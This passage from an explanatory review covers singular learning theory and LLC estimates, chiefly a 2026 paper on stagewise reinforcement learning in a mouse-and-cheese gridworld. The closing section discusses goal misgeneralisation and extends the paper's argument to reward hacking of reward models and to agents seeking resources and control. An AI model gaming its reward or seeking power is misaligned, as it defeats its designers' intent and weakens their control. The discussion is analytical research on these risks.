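Researchers can check the estimator properly only where they know the true value. The main case is deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps between them. *The Local Learning Coefficient*, which introduced the estimator, applied it to such networks with up to 100 million parameters, where its estimates can be accurate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used the known values to choose sampler settings. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives exact values in another setting but leaves testing the estimator against them to future work. The true values for large transformers are unknown, so researchers can't use them to tune the sampler, and good settings vary widely. The five experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed step sizes that differed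 by a factor of up to 300.

This is why the compression results are useful despite their weaknesses. Quantization involves no sampler, tether or β, so the rise in the LLC during training is unlikely to be purely an artefact of those settings. The results can't rule out that the LLC and compressibility both simply follow training time. The sorting network could help to test this, because its LLC falls late in training. If the LLC tracks compressibility, the network should become easier to quantize over that period.

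## Stages of learning in reinforcement learning, 2026

The sorting network and the Pythia models learned from fixed datasets, but in reinforcement learning the data an agent sees depend on its own behavior. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning and tested it on a small simulated agent. Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals and David Quarel, all at Timaeus, are equal authors, and their co-authors are Matthew Farrugia-Roberts of the University of Oxford and Daniel Murfet. The paper appeared in January 2026, and a revision dated 10 November corrects the theory and reports new training runs.

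### From loss to regret

The agent chooses actions using a policy, which here is a neural network with parameters w. A trajectory is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The regret G(w) is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's expected return.

Bayesian statistics needs a probability for the data under each setting of the parameters, and a reward is not a probability. The authors bridge the gap with a principle from control theory, that probability falls exponentially with cost. After n trajectories, the weight of a setting w is proportional to

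prior(w) · exp(−n · Gₙ(w))

where Gₙ(w) estimates the regret from those trajectories.

The estimate needs a correction, because the trajectories usually come from other policies, such as the agent's own earlier ones. A policy that turns left more often than they did would produce more trajectories with left turns. The authors therefore reweight each trajectory:

Gₙ(w) = average of [ (probability of the trajectory under w ÷ its probability under the policy that produced it) × shortfall ]

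The shortfall is the best expected return from the agent's starting point minus the return the agent got. Suppose a trajectory goes left at two points where the old policy did so with probability 1/4 and the new policy does so with probability 1/2. If the policies otherwise agree, the trajectory gets a weight of 4, because it is four times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. Computing this ratio doesn't require knowing how the environment works, because the environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

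### How much data a better policy needs

The main theorem recovers the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, with regret in place of loss. For a region of parameter space around a local minimum of the regret, the free energy is, to leading order,

F = n · G + λ · log n

where λ is again the LLC, and a Bayesian learner favours the region with the lowest F.

Now compare a simple policy, with regret G₁ and LLC λ₁, with a better but more complex one, with G₂ and λ₂. They tie when

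n · G₁ + λ₁ · log n = n · G₂ + λ₂ · log n

Writing δG for G₁ − G₂ and δλ for λ₂ − λ₁, and rearranging, gives the critical data size n*:

n* / log n* = δλ / δG

The learner prefers the simple policy below n* and the better policy above it. This switch can be abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on F, and the authors call it a Bayesian phase transition.

For example, the average LLC estimates for the first two stages of the experiment are 28.4 and 126.2. With an assumed regret gap of 0.1, δλ/δG is 97.8/0.1 = 978, and n* is about 8,900 trajectories. With a gap of 0.05, n* would be about 19,300.

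### Where the theorem applies

The theorem covers environments that are deterministic or nearly so. It requires that no trajectory can earn more than the best expected return from its starting point. A lottery violates this condition because a lucky ticket pays far more than the best strategy earns on average. Other tasks that depend heavily on luck are likely to violate it too. The theorem also requires that the network be able to represent an optimal policy.

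The January version got this condition wrong. It compared every trajectory with a single overall average, and assumed that an optimal policy would almost always match that average in a deterministic environment. But in the paper's experiment, an agent that starts close to the reward earns more than one that starts far away. The revision compares each trajectory with the best return from its starting point. The authors thank Edmund Lau for finding an error in the original assumption.

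They also added a condition for local minima that are not global. This matters because the early stages of training are not optimal policies, and a theorem about optimal policies alone could not compare them. Near such a minimum, with w₀ for the parameters at the minimum, the new condition is

average of (change in a trajectory's reweighted shortfall)² ≤ C · (G(w) − G(w₀))

for some constant C. In other words, if moving away from the minimum barely changes the true regret, it must also barely change what each trajectory contributes to the estimate. Otherwise noise in the data could swamp the λ log n term.

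### The mouse and the cheese

The test environment is an 11 by 11 grid in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, and an attempt ends when it reaches the cheese or runs out of time. Reaching the cheese on step T gives a reward of γ^(T−1), where γ is slightly below 1, so shorter routes earn more. The cheese is equally likely to be anywhere in a fraction α of the attempts, and is in the top-left corner in the rest.

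The mouse's policy is a convolutional network, a type designed for images, which takes the whole grid as input. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly. They estimated the LLC with the same kind of sampling as in the earlier papers, using about five GPU-hours per checkpoint.

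They trained agents in twelve settings, each combining a value of α with a γ of 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99, and used 14 or 15 random seeds per setting. The agents typically kept one kind of policy for a long time and then switched quickly to another. To study the LLC more closely, they made 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, and 23 of these passed through all three main phases.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC, November | Mean LLC, January |
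|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 31 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 107 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 562 |

The January runs used α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975. The order of the phases is the same in both versions, but the third value differs greatly. This is another reason to trust the order of LLC estimates more than their size.

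At each transition the regret drops and the LLC jumps, a pattern the authors call opposing staircases. But late in the last phase, the LLC slowly falls while the mouse's behaviour hardly changes. The authors interpret this as training settling into a simpler representation of the same policy. The sorting network's LLC also fell late in training, but its loss improved at the same time, so the mouse is a somewhat cleaner example of a network becoming simpler without a clear gain in performance.

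Phase 2 may not meet the added condition for local minima. When the cheese is not on the way to the corner, the mouse can take many routes there, all with the same regret. Policies that take different routes produce different trajectories, so their estimated regrets can differ even though their true regrets are equal. The condition appears to exclude such ties.

### Complexity or performance?

The LLC estimate may simply measure how well the mouse performs, because a good policy has more return to lose than a bad one when the sampler disturbs the network. The estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret under these disturbances. An estimate of 329 therefore means that the disturbed policies lose about 0.33 of return on average, when even a perfect mouse earns less than 1. The paper notes a related problem: the sampler can drift to policies so poor that their regret gives little information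 about the starting point. This is less of a concern in ordinary supervised learning, where the loss has no upper limit.

Better performance probably doesn't account for the whole pattern. From phase 1 to phase 3, the LLC estimate rises nearly twelvefold, while the return rises only about two and a half times, by a rough calculation from the grid's layout. The estimate also declines slowly in the last phase, with no corresponding change in the regret. Elliott and colleagues tested whether the estimate is a linear function of the regret across the three phases, and rejected this with p ≈ 0.0001. The overall size of the network's parameters doesn't explain the steps either, since it grows steadily throughout training.

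The best evidence would be a change in the LLC with no change in regret. To look for one, the researchers estimated the LLC using only attempts with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2 and 3 are both perfect. In January they reported averages of 103 and 246 for the two phases, and in the abstract they presented this as a sign that the LLC detects changes in the underlying algorithm as well as in performance. But the estimates for phase 3 had a spread of 149, and they dropped the claim from the November conclusion. They now write in an appendix that the transition is often visible as a spike or a change of slope, with much more variation within and between runs than in the main measurements.

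### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The theorem describes a Bayesian learner, whereas the mouse learned by gradient descent, and the authors treat the relation between the two as an open problem. They work from a hypothesis in earlier work co-written by Murfet that a Bayesian transition underlies each sudden transition in training. If so, the LLC should rise when the regret drops, and they found that it does. But this is a weak test, because almost any theory would predict that a better policy in this grid is more complex.

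The numbers fit the hypothesis less well. In their analysis of when agents leave phase 1, the authors found that the number of gradient steps before phase 2 is close to

−180 + 688 · α + 15 / (1 − γ)

For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 this gives about 990 steps. Each step uses at least 9,600 trajectories, so the agent has seen more than nine million by the time it changes policy. The critical size in the example above was about 8,900. For the two to match, the regret gap would have to be about 0.0002 instead of 0.1, but the layout of the grid suggests a gap of 0.1 to 0.15. The formula therefore can't predict when the agent will change policy, at least if n is the number of trajectories seen.

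α controls how often the cheese is placed at random. More frequent random placement widens the regret gap between phases 1 and 2, which should make the transition happen earlier unless δλ also grows, but in the experiments it happened later.

A further difficulty is that gradient descent spent a long time in phase 2, whereas the leading-order theory, on the November figures, predicts that a Bayesian learner would go straight from phase 1 to phase 3. When the cheese is placed at random, a phase 2 mouse misses it about 71% of the time, which puts the regret gap between phases 2 and 3 at about 0.37. The LLC gap is about 203, so the critical size for this transition is roughly 4,600 trajectories, fewer than for the transition from phase 1 to phase 2. The order of the two critical sizes would reverse only if the first regret gap were above about 0.18. The straight-line test also supports skipping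 phase 2, since the LLC rose more per unit of return gained in the first transition than in the second. However, relying on these LLC estimates is risky, and with the January averages the theory would probably include phase 2.

Critics had raised the general problem before. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) focused on generalisation, arguing that the theory explains little about which solutions neural networks tend to learn. The argument rests on a small polynomial model in which the learning coefficient ranks an intuitively less plausible function as the simpler one. In the replies, a defender answered that the coefficient measures how hard a function is to represent in a particular model, not how simple it is in itself. The defender also listed the gap between the Bayesian posterior and gradient descent among the unresolved questions, and another commenter thought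 this gap much more important than many people realise. Skalse agreed that the theory would probably be useful for understanding phase shifts and training dynamics, which is how Elliott and colleagues use it.

The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* goes further and doubts that the theory's formulas describe realistic networks even when the learning is Bayesian. The formulas hold when the amount of data grows without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed, and large networks may need an impossible amount of data to get close to that limit. The mouse's network has roughly 200,000 parameters, so a critical size of several thousand trajectories is little data by comparison. The post still praises Timaeus's experiments, and recommends treating them as measurements in the style of statistical physics that don't depend on the singular theory being right.

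### What it could mean for alignment

Elliott and colleagues contrast two pictures of training. In the usual one, an agent gradually refines a policy, and if it falls short of the best policy, it needs more computing power or a better training method. In theirs, an early policy can be a different kind of solution altogether, and a simple policy can keep a better one from emerging. A Bayesian learner prefers the simple policy as long as

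δλ > (n / log n) · δG

If the better policy is the one the designers wanted, the agent may settle on the wrong goal even though the reward is correct.

This is one explanation for goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent performs well in training but has learned a goal that leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. For example, if training stopped in phase 2, the mouse would head for the corner, although the designers wanted it to find the cheese. When α is zero, the cheese is always in the corner during training, and earlier work on the same environment found that the agent learns to seek the corner wherever the cheese is.

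The inequality also suggests why rare situations are a problem. If random placement fell from 60% of attempts to 0.6%, the regret gap between phases 2 and 3 would shrink a hundredfold. With the same LLC values, the critical size would grow from about 4,600 trajectories to about 730,000. At α = 0 the gap is zero, so no amount of data would favour the cheese-seeking policy.

The paper extends the argument to reward hacking, where an agent exploits flaws in how its designers measure success. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model might learn that longer answers are better because this is simpler than recognising quality, and training would then amplify the error. The paper also applies the argument to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all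 benefit from gaining resources and control. For an agent trained on many tasks, seeking resources everywhere might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each task, and a Bayesian learner could then prefer it even though its regret is higher.

The paper gives no experimental support for either extension. In the gridworld experiment, one small agent passed through simpler, worse policies before finding the right one, and the LLC estimates put those policies in the expected order. The experiment does not show that simplicity held the agent back. The resource-seeking extension depends on whether a resource-seeking policy has a lower LLC than the alternatives, and Skalse's polynomial is a reason not to judge this by intuition.

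The authors hope to apply their methods to the reinforcement learning of large language models. They also propose using the theory to change the situations in which an agent starts, so that training favours the policies its designers want. The cheese environment would be a natural place to start, since α already controls how much a corner-seeking mouse loses.
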